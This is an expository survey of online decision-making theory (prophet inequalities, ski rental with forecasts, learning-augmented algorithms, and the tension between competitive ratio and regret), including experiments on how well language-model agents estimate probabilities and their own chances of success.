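- The prophet's reward is never more than t plus all of these excesses, so 2t ≤ t + S, which means that S ≥ t.
- The seller receives t with probability p, plus the excess of the accepted offer. The seller reaches any given offer with probability at least 1 − p, because that is the chance that no offer at all exceeds t. Whether the seller reaches an offer is independent of its size, so the expected excess is at least (1 − p) · S.

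The seller's expected reward is therefore at least p · t + (1 − p) · S, which is at least t.

A threshold set at half of the prophet's reward has the same guarantee as one that some offer has a 50% chance of exceeding, but the two can perform very differently. In the example with three offers, the first threshold is 37.5 and has an expected reward of 65.1. The second is 79.4 and has an expected reward of only 44.8, because the seller ends up with nothing half the time.

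No policy can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected value. Suppose the first offer is certain to be 1, and the second is 100 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. The seller expects 1 from either offer, while the prophet expects 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. Making the second offer rarer and proportionally larger brings the ratio as close to one half as desired.

In one-way search, no rule could guarantee any fixed share of the planner's result without limits on the price. Here the offers can be as large as the distributions allow, and a rule can still achieve half on average, but the offers must be independent. Suppose a price starts at 1 and each day either doubles or falls to 0 for good, with equal probability. The seller expects 1 no matter when they sell. With ten possible doublings, the prophet expects 6, and this figure grows with the number of days.

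*Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy* (Azize, Molina and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that a seller who doesn't know the distributions can still secure half the expected highest offer, given one past observation from each distribution. The seller uses the highest of these observations as the threshold. This threshold has the same distribution as the highest actual offer, so each is equally likely to be the larger.

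*The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) shows how sensitive this rule is to small changes in the threshold. Suppose the first offer is always 1, and the second is 1,024 with probability 1/10 and otherwise 0. The prophet expects 103.3. A seller who uses the highest past observation as the threshold, and tosses a coin to decide whether to accept an offer equal to it, expects 51.65, exactly half. A seller who sets the threshold at 90% of the highest observation expects only 11.1, because nine times out of ten the highest observation is 1 and this seller takes the first offer before seeing the second.

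### A simulated coding agent

Vatsa and Eiers built a small simulated world in which they could calculate any policy's expected cost exactly. In it, a coding agent works on tasks where each move takes time and some important facts are hidden. The agent can be in any of 46 observable states.

They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a one-page description and asked it to estimate the probabilities of each move's outcomes. They then used *dynamic programming*, the same backward reasoning that the seller uses, to calculate a table of the best move in each state from these estimates. Following the table took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as following one calculated from the true probabilities. They also had language models choose the moves directly. The last column below divides each time by the time taken by a controller that knows the hidden facts.

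| Controller | Expected minutes per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the hidden state | 18.82 | 1 |
| Keeps probabilities for the hidden state | 27.9 | 1.48 |
| Dynamic-programming table | 29.94 | 1.59 |
| Language model, after reasoning | 32.21 | 1.71 |
| Language model, quick judgment | 32.96 | 1.75 |
| Treats the likeliest hidden state as certain | 238.8 | 12.69 |

These are average ratios, like the skier's 1.14, not competitive ratios. Each divides one expected cost by another under a single set of probabilities, so changing the probabilities would change all the figures. If the comparator takes 10 minutes on each of ten tasks, and a controller matches it on nine but takes 100 minutes on the tenth, the controller's average ratio is 1.9, although its ratio on the tenth task is 10. The comparator knows the hidden state but not necessarily how every later chance event will turn out,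 so it may do worse than the offline optimum used in a competitive ratio.

The gap between 27.9 and 18.82 is still useful to know. No move available to the agent reveals the remaining hidden information, and looking up to six moves ahead made almost no difference. The controller in the last row treats a forecast as a certainty, and it gets stuck in loops because it keeps acting on a guess it never revises.

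The experiment favours forecasts in some ways. Claude wrote the world, including its probabilities, so a Claude model may have found them unusually easy to estimate. The list of states was also designed to contain what the table needed. The reasoned choices came from an older model, Claude Opus 5, so the experiment may exaggerate their shortfall.

Forecasts mattered in some existing benchmark tasks and hardly at all in others. In simulated telephone support, an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 31 of 114 cases alone and 102 when a controller made the recurring decisions. It still solved 97 when the controller ran its checks in random order, so most of the gain came from running every check, not from estimating which fault was most likely. Forecasts made more difference in stock ordering, where better estimates of demand and delivery times raised a standard rule's score from 0.445 to 0.531.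 Choosing orders to maximize expected reward raised the score further, to 0.611.

Vatsa and Eiers also acknowledge that expected cost ignores risk, and that people who often deal with an agent could learn its fixed policy and exploit it. The agent's success may then invalidate the assumption that nobody is choosing the future to hurt it.

### Giving a language model the odds

A language model may use probabilities well once it has them. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests this with a puzzle in which one of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess a box at once or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the eventual reward by γ. The best policy is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.6 for guessing at once and 0.45 for checking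 first. If γ is 0.8, checking first is better because its expected reward rises to 0.74, while that of guessing stays at 0.6.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best policy in 94% of problems when the prompt included the probabilities and 23% when it didn't. The comparison is partly unfair, since the best policy can't be worked out without the probabilities. The model also needed to reason. With reasoning switched off, it followed the best policy in only 20% of problems, even with the probabilities.

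The gains were much smaller in tasks where the probabilities had to be estimated. In one, the model had to decide whether to answer a factual question directly or look up the answer and take a penalty. Ding and colleagues corrected the model's stated confidence using past results and put the corrected figure in the prompt. The average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In the other, the agent had to read a data file of unknown format and could test its guesses about the format before running code. Adding format estimates based on the file's name raised a trained agent's reward from 0.259 to 0.268. Without them, the trained agent always ran a test first, even when running code would have revealed the format at a smaller penalty.

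### Do models know what they can do?

An agent that decides which tasks to take on needs a forecast of its own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned \$1 and an incorrect one lost \$1, so an agent maximizing expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

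Every model overestimated its chances of success and remained overconfident after seeing its own failures. Yet their decisions were close to rational given their estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, and its choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility with some risk aversion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although it got only slightly better at telling which tasks it could solve.

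In this experiment the forecast was the weak point, whereas in the simulated coding world the model's estimates were good enough and its choices were worse. The tasks may explain the difference. Accepting a contract requires comparing one probability with a threshold, but choosing moves in the coding world requires planning several steps ahead. It is also probably easier to estimate a world's odds from a one-page description than to estimate from a programming task how likely a model is to solve it.

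Better models have been released since the study, whose newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the contract experiment didn't let models reason before giving an estimate. Another experiment, on longer programming tasks, allowed reasoning, but the reasoning models were no better at predicting their success. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail.

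## The case for using forecasts within a worst-case limit

A skier who trusts a forecast of short seasons may never buy skis, and if the forecast is wrong, the cost of renting can grow without limit. The standard worst-case rule limits this loss but gives up the savings that a good forecast would allow. A *learning-augmented algorithm* uses the forecast while limiting the loss if the forecast is wrong.

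Learned forecasts are often accurate, but they come with no guarantee and can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. With a worst-case limit in place, an agent can benefit from a forecast without knowing how reliable it is. If the forecaster improves, the agent's results improve too, and nobody has to redo the proof of the limit.

Such an algorithm has two competitive ratios, its *consistency* when the forecast is exactly right and its *robustness* when the forecast may be arbitrarily wrong.

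### The ski-rental rule

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) starts with a skier who fully trusts the forecast. This skier buys on the first day if the predicted season is at least B days, and otherwise never buys. The cost is at most OPT plus the forecast's error in days, so the consistency is 1. But this strategy has no robustness guarantee. If B = 100 and the forecast is 99 days, but the season lasts 10,000 days, the skier pays 10,000 and the planner pays 100.

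Their remedy is to choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and buy

- at the start of day λB if the forecast is at least B days,
- at the start of day B/λ if the forecast is shorter.

A smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. At λ = 1, the skier buys on day B regardless of the forecast, which is the best deterministic rule when there is no forecast.

When the forecast is for a long season, a skier who reaches day λB buys then and pays at most λB + B in total. If the forecast is right, the planner pays B, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. The worst forecast error occurs when the season ends on the day of purchase. The planner then pays λB, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/λ.

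If the forecast is for a short season and is right, the skier rents throughout, as the planner does. If it is wrong and the season reaches day B/λ, the skier pays at most B/λ + B and the planner pays B, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ. The rule's consistency is therefore 1 + λ and its robustness is 1 + 1/λ.

For λ = 0.5, these bounds are 1.5 and 3. The table gives the exact figures for B = 100.

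| Forecast | Day of purchase | Actual season | Skier pays | Planner pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 50 | 100 days or more | 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 days or more | 50 | 50 days | 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 days | 200 | 60 days | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Under 100 days | 200 | 200 days or more | 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Without a forecast, the best guarantee is 1.99. The skier accepts a worst case of 2.99 in exchange for a ratio of 1.49 or better when the forecast is right. With λ = 0.1, the bounds would be 1.1 when the forecast is right and 11 in the worst case.

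Small forecast errors do limited harm. If the forecast is off by η days, the ratio is at most 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) · OPT). With λ = 0.5 and an OPT of 100, an error of 10 days adds at most 0.2.

### Why the trade-off is unavoidable

No deterministic rule can have consistency 1 + λ and robustness much better than 1 + 1/λ. The proof that Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give is short. Suppose the forecast is longer than (1 + λ)B days. If it is right, the planner pays B, and a skier who rents throughout pays more than (1 + λ)B. The skier must therefore buy on some day t, at a total cost of t − 1 + B. Consistency requires this to be at most (1 + λ)B, so t is at most λB + 1. But the adversary can end the season on day t, when the planner has paid only t. The ratio is then at least

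1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. As in the proofs without forecasts, the two seasons look the same until the skier has to decide.

Randomizing the day of purchase improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Wei and Zhang prove that any randomized rule with robustness γ has consistency of at least γ · ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). For γ = 3, this is about 1.22, compared with 1.5 for a deterministic rule. The randomized rule of Kumar and colleagues essentially achieves this lower bound when B is large.

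The same limit applies to problems that contain ski rental. In online vertex cover, an agent must choose points in a growing network so that every link has a chosen endpoint. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) uses a star-shaped network to prove the limit for deterministic algorithms. Choosing the outer points one by one is like renting, and choosing the centre is like buying.

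### The first simulation

Kumar and colleagues tested their rules with B = 100 and season lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 400 days. Each forecast was the true length plus a normally distributed error with mean zero. They used λ = 0.5 for the deterministic rule and λ = ln(3/2) for the randomized one, so that both had a worst-case ratio of 3. For each size of error, they averaged the ratio over 10,000 seasons.

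Both rules did much better than the corresponding rules without forecasts, even when errors were fairly large. The deterministic rule also beat the best randomized rule without forecasts until the standard deviation of the error reached about 200 days, the length of the average season.

Some of this advantage would exist without forecasts, because three-quarters of the seasons were longer than 100 days, which favours buying early. A skier who ignored the forecast and always bought on day 50 would average a ratio of about 1.50 in this test, compared with 1.74 for buying on day 100. Perfect forecasts would lower the average for λ = 0.5 to about 1.37. The forecast errors were unbiased and independent from one season to the next, so the simulation doesn't show how the rule performs when a forecaster is wrong in the same direction for months.

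### The price of a cap in other problems

In ski rental, the worst-case ratio grows without limit as consistency approaches 1. The trade-off is less severe in other problems. In one, a single machine runs several interruptible jobs of unknown length, and the aim is to minimize the sum of their finishing times. The best schedule runs the jobs from shortest to longest. Without forecasts, sharing the machine equally among unfinished jobs has a ratio of at most 2.

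Kumar and colleagues combine the two methods by giving half of the machine's time to the job with the shortest predicted length and sharing the rest equally. Running equal sharing at half speed at most doubles its finishing times, so the combination has a robustness of 4. Its consistency is 1.5. Wei and Zhang show that when there are only two jobs, a schedule can have perfect consistency and a robustness of 2.

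Switching costs can make it much harder to combine a worst-case limit with near-optimal performance when forecasts are good. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that receives a suggested decision from an AI tool in every round and incurs a cost when it changes its own decision. In the paper's model, a decision's cost exceeds the round's minimum by at least α times its distance from the best decision. For α = 0.5, the paper's lower bound implies that a deterministic agent within 20% of the optimum when the suggestions are perfect must have a worst-case ratio of at least about 2,700, apart from a constant. For an agent within 10%, the figure is about 280 billion. For some targets, no finite worst-case ratio is possible.

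These figures come from allowing costs of almost any shape. If each decision is a single number and the costs are convex, Rutten and colleagues give an algorithm that stays within 10% of the optimum when the suggestions are perfect and has a robustness of 231. Whether a worst-case cap is practical therefore depends heavily on the problem's structure.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Kim and Fan apply a cap to forecasts that give a probability for every season length. They calculate the best day to buy under the forecast. If that day is earlier than day λB, the skier waits until day λB to buy, and if it is later than day B/λ, the skier buys on day B/λ. The robustness is 1 + 1/λ − 1/B.

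This cap would have protected the skier in the previous section who planned never to buy. With B = 10 and λ = 0.5, it makes that skier buy on day 20. If the long seasons last 12 days, as forecast, the skier never has to buy and still pays 4.8 on average. If they last 3,000 days, the skier pays 8.2 on average instead of 602.4.

The distribution also helps when the cap isn't needed. Kim and Fan give an example with λ = 1/3. For B = 90, the season lasts 60 or 180 days with equal probability. Buying after 60 days costs 105 on average. The rule based on a single number buys on day 30 or day 270, and costs about 120 on average either way.

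They also developed a randomized version and tested it with B = 50 and robustness fixed at 1.7. When seasons lasted 30 days with probability 0.7 and 120 days otherwise, this version cost 4% more than the best policy for that distribution, while an adapted version of Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule cost 24% more. When seasons were spread evenly between 1 and 100 days, their version cost 16% more and the adapted rule 18% more.

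A cap limits the harm from large errors, but an algorithm can still be sensitive to small ones. In the earlier example with seasons of 3 or 30 days, buying on day 4 was best. If the short seasons actually last 4 days, the skier buys skis on the last day of most seasons, and the average cost rises from 5.0 to 13.

Cui and Dinitz deal with this by delaying the purchase by √B days, about 3 in that example, where B = 10. The average cost is then 5.6 if the forecast is right and 6.4 if the short seasons last 4 days. Their full algorithm also caps the delay by buying soon after the point where the forecast gives little chance of a longer season. Its extra cost over the best policy for the true distribution is of order √B if the forecast is right and never more than order B log B. They prove that any algorithm that achieves the √B bound must have an extra cost of at least order B log B under some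 bad forecasts.

### Signals and step-by-step guidance

Reliable information can improve the worst-case ratio even when it reveals little. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals*, Cardas, Perotin and Simon (2026) let the adversary choose the season's length, but the skier receives one signal at a uniformly random moment during the season. The signal lowers the best possible ratio from 2 to about 1.478 for a deterministic rule, and from about 1.58 to about 1.438 for a randomized one.

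A simple rule has a ratio of 1.489. With skis priced at 100, the skier never buys if the signal arrives before about day 12. If it arrives between then and day 37, the skier buys on day 100. If no signal has arrived by day 37, the skier buys that day. Renting forever is expensive in a long season, but a long season rarely has such an early signal. In a season of 1,000 days, the chance is about 1.2%, so this risk adds about 12 to the expected cost. In a season of 10,000 days, the chance is a tenth as large and the total rent is ten times as high, so the added cost is the same.

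The guarantee weakens only slightly if the signal's timing is not quite uniform. However, the rule doesn't limit the loss from a false signal, so anyone who could fake an early one could make the skier rent indefinitely.

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that works for many problems. At every step, the agent receives a recommended action, which is good with probability 1 − β and otherwise chosen by an adversary. The agent follows it with probability τ and otherwise does what an ordinary online algorithm would do. In paging with room for 100 pages and τ = 0.5, the competitive ratio is at most 4 if all the recommendations are good and at most about 20.7 if all are bad. The bound for the Marking algorithm alone is about 10.4.

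These guarantees hold over every stretch of requests, not only the whole sequence. A separate monitor can therefore lower τ when it detects that the recommendations are getting worse, and the new guarantee holds from that point on. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits long sequences better than single decisions such as ski rental.

### Which guarantees have proofs

In their September 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues separate guarantees that are provably the best possible from those that might still be improved. The first group includes deterministic ski rental, at least for large B, and searching a sorted list with a predicted distribution. In paging with predicted request times, a small gap remains between the best algorithm and the known limit. Many results on scheduling and resource allocation have no matching limit.

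Several well-known learned systems have test results but no proven guarantees. The survey's examples include the paging policies LRB and Parrot. Adding a safeguard designed for paging gives both perfect consistency and a robustness of 2Hₖ₋₁ + 2, which is about 12.4 for 100 pages. Perfect consistency is therefore compatible with a reasonable worst-case limit in paging, although not in ski rental.

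The survey found no work proving that a particular language model's predictions meet the conditions of such a theorem on every input. This matters less for robustness than for consistency. The ski-rental proof allows arbitrary forecasts, so the cap holds for any number a language model might produce. But the proof can't show how often the model's forecasts will be good enough to justify the extra risk.

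### Who sets λ?

The user has to choose λ before knowing how wrong the forecast will be, and one way is to start from the largest acceptable ratio. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) lets the user set a robustness r, which limits the purchase to times between B/(r − 1) and B(r − 1). With B = 100 and r = 3, the skier can buy at any time from day 50 to day 200. This works for users who know how much loss they can accept, but it doesn't tell them whether the forecast justifies that risk.

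Answering that question requires an estimate of the forecast's reliability. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) derives λ from the probability Q that the forecast is right. If Q = 0.9, λ should be about 0.28, and the average ratio is at most 1.35. If Q = 0.99, λ should be about 0.1, and the average ratio is at most 1.10. But if the user assumes Q is 0.99 when it is really 0.9, the bound on the average ratio rises to about 2.05, slightly worse than ignoring the forecast. The worst-case limit still holds, but choosing λ well requires the kind of probability that competitive analysis was meant to avoid. If the forecaster is a language model, asking it for that probability may not help, because language models tend to overestimate their own success.

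When decisions repeat, past records can show how much to trust a forecast. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025) uses forecasts of the probability that a ski season will be long. The forecasts are *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the seasons given a 70% chance of being long turn out to be long. The skier follows the ordinary worst-case rule unless this probability is high enough. With perfect calibration and a mean squared error of 0.01, the average competitive ratio is at most 1.2. *Learning-Augmented Control* (2025) instead adjusts how much weight the forecast gets at every step of a control problem, based on the results so far. A skier with only one season can't do this, because they learn whether the forecast was right too late to change their decision.

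### Many copies, one forecast

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each face a separate ski-rental problem with B = 100 and λ = 0.5. Each copy has a forecast of a short season, which has a 95% chance of being right. If the forecast is right, the copy pays no more than the planner. If it is wrong, the season lasts at least 200 days and the copy pays 199 more than the planner.

If the errors are independent, about 50 copies are wrong, and the total excess is about 10,000 and rarely above 14,000. If all the copies use the same model and make the same errors, the total excess is zero 95% of the time and 199,000 the other 5%. The average excess is the same in both cases, and no copy's ratio exceeds 2.99. But an owner who can absorb a loss of 20,000 is safe in the first case and has a 5% chance of ruin in the second.

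The limit of 3 still holds for the group as a whole if the copies' problems are separate. Kumar and colleagues treat a data centre with varying demand as a set of parallel ski-rental problems, and the same ratios apply to its total cost. Zhao and colleagues point out that guarantees for individual components carry over to a system only under certain conditions on how their costs and optima combine. If 1,000 copies try to buy on the same day and drive up the price, the B in each copy's rule is wrong and the limit no longer applies.

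Shared errors also weaken guarantees that assume independence. Dallot and colleagues assume that each recommendation is good or bad independently of the others, but a fault in a shared model could make every recommendation bad for a long stretch. The paging agent's guarantee for that stretch would be 20.7, even if only a small fraction of the year's recommendations were bad.

### Losses outside the cost function

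Robustness limits only the costs that the model includes. Zhao and colleagues note that most competitive ratios leave out the cost of producing the forecast. In the example with B = 100 and λ = 0.5, a correct forecast of a long season reduces the skier's cost from 199 to 149. If the forecast itself costs 50, the skier saves nothing and still takes on the higher risk.

Other omitted harms are harder to add to the cost function. Wei and Zhang give the example of a company choosing whether to pay for cloud servers on demand or reserve them for a year. Suppose an agent puts off the reservation because of a forecast of low demand, and the provider then runs out of on-demand servers. The agent's server bill may stay within three times the optimum even though the company's customers lose service. The company could add a charge for outages to the cost function, but it would then need a new rule and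 a new proof, because the limit of 3 was derived only from the prices of renting and buying.

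## Can one agent have both a low competitive ratio and low regret?

A firm that lets an automatic controller run its equipment might want both a regret bound, which guarantees that the controller never does much worse than the best fixed setting, and a competitive ratio, which guarantees that it stays within some factor of a planner who knew the future. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) concluded that no algorithm can give both. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (Daniely and Mansour, 2019) proved that an algorithm can give both in a setting that appears to overlap with the earlier one. The two measures differ in several ways, and the answer depends on which of these differences remain in the comparison.

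### Four differences between the measures

| | Usual regret bound | Usual competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Form of comparison | Difference | Ratio |
| Comparator | Best fixed policy | Planner who can move |
| Switching costs | Ignored | Counted |
| Information | Agent acts, then sees the cost | Agent sees the cost, then acts |

Lookahead and switching costs are facts about the agent's situation. The comparator and the form of comparison are up to whoever keeps score.

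The two comparators are the ends of a scale set by α, the factor that multiplies the planner's normal penalty for each move. At α = 1, the planner is the ordinary offline optimum, and as α grows, it moves less until it becomes the best fixed policy. Andrew and colleagues use this scale to check whether an intermediate comparator would avoid the conflict they found.

### A ratio needs a meaningful zero

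Suppose an agent's total loss over 100 rounds is 150 and the planner's is 50. The ratio is 3 and the difference is 100. Adding 10 to the loss of every option in every round raises the totals to 1,150 and 1,050. The difference is still 100, but the ratio falls to about 1.1. The additive constant in the definition of the competitive ratio can't offset this change, because the constant must not grow with the number of rounds.

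A competitive ratio is meaningful only if zero on the scale means no cost. This holds for costs in dollars or minutes. But a dissatisfaction score from 1 to 5 could just as well run from 0 to 4, and that shift would change every ratio without changing the agent. Regret is a difference, so the shift doesn't affect it, but regret does depend on the unit. Counting in cents instead of dollars multiplies regret by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

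### Smoothed online convex optimization

Andrew and colleagues study a problem close to the metrical task system, but with a continuous range of positions. In *smoothed online convex optimization*, the agent chooses a point x in a convex set, such as the interval from 0 to 1. Each round t brings a convex cost function cₜ, one whose graph never bulges upwards between two of its points. The agent pays

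cₜ(xₜ) + ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖,

which is the running cost at its position plus the distance it has moved. In a data centre, x could be the number of active servers. Too few cause delays and too many waste energy, while turning servers on and off has costs of its own.

In this setting, algorithms designed for one measure do badly on the other. Online gradient descent takes a small step downhill on the most recent cost function. If the steps shrink like 1/√t, its regret is of order √T. Including switching costs doesn't change that order, because the steps add up to only about 2√T. But it has no finite competitive ratio. Lazy Capacity Provisioning, designed for data centres, has a competitive ratio of 3 in one dimension, but its regret grows in proportion to T.

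### A conflict between two ways of timing

The first impossibility theorem compares the two measures in their usual forms, regret with no lookahead and competitive ratio with one step of lookahead. The proof needs only one sequence of costs. Suppose position x, between 0 and 1, costs 20x in odd rounds and 20(1 − x) in even rounds. Any fixed position then costs 20 over each pair of rounds, or 1,000 over 100 rounds. A planner who moves to the zero-cost end each round incurs a total cost of about 100, all from movement.

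We can score an agent's list of positions in two ways. The regret score pairs each cost with the position the agent held when the cost arrived, while the ratio score pairs it with the agent's next position, which it chose after seeing the cost. The table ignores small effects in the first and last rounds.

| Agent's positions | Running cost, regret timing | Regret | Total cost, ratio timing | Ratio |
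|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the cheap end for the coming cost | 0 | −1,000 | 2,100 | 21 |
| Always halfway | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Always at the cheap end for the last cost | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 |

The two running costs always add up to about 2,000, because a position with a low cost in one round has a correspondingly high cost in the next. An agent with no regret has a running cost of at most 1,000 under the first timing, so its running cost under the second is at least about 1,000 and its ratio is at least 10. Steeper costs can raise this lower bound as high as desired.

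Even an agent that knew the whole future sequence would face this conflict, because no list of positions scores well under both timings. A deployed agent either sees the current cost before it acts or doesn't, so it never has to satisfy both timings at once. The theorem is a reason not to combine a regret bound from one literature with a competitive ratio from the other as if they described the same agent.

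### Without lookahead

A second theorem uses the same timing for both measures and gives the agent no lookahead. The adversary computes the agent's expected position for the coming round. If it is at most one half, the adversary sets the cost to 20(1 − x), and otherwise to 20x. The agent therefore incurs an average cost of at least 10 per round, while a planner incurs at most 1, for moving, so the agent's competitive ratio is at least 10.

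Andrew and colleagues' bound on the ratio holds for every algorithm, whatever its regret. Even an agent that ignored regret would have a ratio of at least 10. So although they present this theorem as a choice between regret proportional to T and a high ratio, it doesn't show that lowering one measure must raise the other. It shows how much lookahead matters to the ratio, as the coin-toss example did in the discussion of fixed policies.

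The bound also depends on where zero cost is set. If every position costs an extra b per round, the bound becomes (10 + b)/(1 + b). For b = 100, that is about 1.09, although the agent faces the same decisions and has the same regret.

### Trading one measure for the other

Andrew and colleagues also found an algorithm that comes close to satisfying both measures in one dimension, even with the mismatched timing. *Randomly Biased Greedy* keeps a work function, like the algorithm for the two depots, but calculates it as if moving cost θ times its real price, with θ at least 1. At the start, it draws one random number r between −1 and 1. In each round, it goes to the point x that minimizes

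w(x) + r · θ · ‖x‖,

where w is the work function so far. The random number is a lasting bias towards or away from the starting point, and it is the only randomness the algorithm uses.

Let OPT_θ be the planner's lowest cost when every move has the inflated price. Andrew and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected running cost is at most OPT_θ and its expected moving cost, at the real price, is at most OPT_θ/θ. Both guarantees follow:

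- Inflating the price of moves by θ raises the planner's total at most θ-fold, so OPT_θ ≤ θ · OPT. The algorithm's total is then at most (1 + 1/θ) · θ · OPT, which is (1 + θ) · OPT.
- One option for the planner is to move once to the best fixed point and stay. OPT_θ therefore exceeds the cost of that point by at most a multiple of θ. The moving cost adds a term of order T/θ, and so does the lack of lookahead, because acting one round late costs at most the slope of the cost function times the distance moved.

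Regret is thus of order T/θ or θ, whichever is larger. The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million rounds.

| θ | Competitive ratio | Order of regret | Order of regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

If θ grows very slowly with T, regret per round goes to zero while the ratio rises as slowly as desired. This is nearly the best possible result for the mismatched timing, because the first theorem rules out a constant ratio.

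### The case of matched timing

Andrew and colleagues call Theorem 4 perhaps their most interesting theorem. In its setting, the agent has lookahead and switching costs count under both measures, so the agent faces a single, well-defined problem. Although good algorithms exist for each measure separately, the theorem states that any algorithm has either regret proportional to T or a competitive ratio above any chosen number.

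Other researchers considered the question settled. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (2015) says that achieving both is impossible even in one dimension with linear costs, and *Implementation of Algorithms for Right-Sizing Data Centers* (2021) repeats the claim two years after Daniely and Mansour published their paper.

The goals may not conflict here, because with matched timing both guarantees are upper limits on the same number, the agent's total cost. One limit is a multiple of OPT, and the other is the cost of the best fixed policy plus a small amount. An agent satisfies both if it always does about as well as the better of two algorithms, one built for each measure.

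### Combining two algorithms

Daniely and Mansour use this idea to prove a theorem for every metrical task system with finitely many states and running costs between 0 and 1. They assume that the adversary is oblivious and that the agent knows the number of rounds, T. Given any base algorithm, they build an agent with the same competitive ratio and with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the largest distance between states. The regret bound holds over every run of consecutive rounds, so it also bounds interval regret.

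Multiplicative weights can't do this on its own, because it would follow the better of the two algorithms with an extra cost of order √T relative to both. If OPT stays at 50 for a million rounds, an extra cost of 1,000 is far more than a ratio of 3 allows, and the additive constant can't cover it because it can't grow with T. The combination therefore has to incur almost no extra cost relative to the base algorithm and the full √T only relative to the other.

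Daniely and Mansour extend a method by Michael Kapralov and Rina Panigrahy that has this property. The agent keeps a running figure for how far the low-regret algorithm is ahead of the base algorithm:

new lead = (1 − 1/T) · old lead + base algorithm's cost − other algorithm's cost.

It follows the low-regret algorithm with a probability g that depends only on this lead. While the lead is zero or negative, g is zero. Above that, in a simplified version where changing algorithms costs 1, g is the solution of

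8 · g′(x) = x · g(x)/T + 1/T,

up to the point where it reaches 1. For a million rounds, this gives the following probabilities.

| Lead of the low-regret algorithm | Probability of following it |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 8,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 11,200 or more | 100% |

The agent starts out following the base algorithm and commits to the other only after a long run of evidence. It never ends up more than 1 worse off than the base algorithm. The proof uses Φ, the area under the curve g from zero to the current lead. In each round, the agent's gain from partly following the other algorithm, minus its loss from changing its probabilities, is at least the increase in Φ minus 1/T. Since Φ starts at zero and is never negative, the agent's net gain over T rounds is at least −1.

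The agent incurs extra cost relative to the low-regret algorithm because it waits for the lead to reach about 11,100 before following that algorithm fully. The proof bounds this extra cost at roughly 30,000 over the million rounds, or 0.03 per round.

The agent gets the bound on every run of rounds by using several low-regret algorithms, each designed for runs of a different length. It combines the base algorithm with one of them, combines the result with the next, and so on. At each stage, the existing combination is the protected algorithm, so the final combination keeps the base algorithm's ratio.

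For paging, the method keeps the Marking algorithm's ratio of 2Hₖ and adds low regret against the best fixed set of pages. If that set lacks a requested page, the comparator fetches it and then restores the set, at a cost of 2. A paging system with 200 pages and room for 100 has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ states, but Daniely and Mansour found a way to run the algorithm without listing them. The method accepts any base algorithm, so for the k-server problem it can now keep the work function algorithm's ratio of k. Daniely and Mansour have no efficient version for k-server, and they prove that an efficient version would yield a better approximation for *k-median*, the problem of choosing k sites to keep total distances short, than any known at the time.

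### Why the two theorems disagree

The costs in Theorem 4 are x/2 and (1 − x)/2, for a position x between 0 and 1. Because these costs are linear, staying at position p has the same running cost as being at 1 with probability p and at 0 otherwise. Changing the position by some amount also costs the same as changing the probability by that amount. So the problem is a metrical task system with two states, and Daniely and Mansour's theorem covers it. Their agent knows T, but the earlier proof also works for an agent that knows T, so the two theorems can't both hold as stated.

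The proof of Theorem 4 divides time into long segments. In each segment, costs first favour position 1 and then favour 0 for at least two-thirds of the segment, which makes 0 the best fixed position. During the first part, the adversary tracks how far the agent's cost exceeds the cost of staying at 0. If this excess passes a small threshold, the adversary immediately switches to costs that favour 0, and the agent has positive regret for the segment. If the excess never passes the threshold, the agent must have stayed close to 0 while costs favoured 1, so its cost is many times the planner's. Andrew and colleagues then argue that low total regret requires almost all segments to be of this second kind, which makes the overall competitive ratio high.

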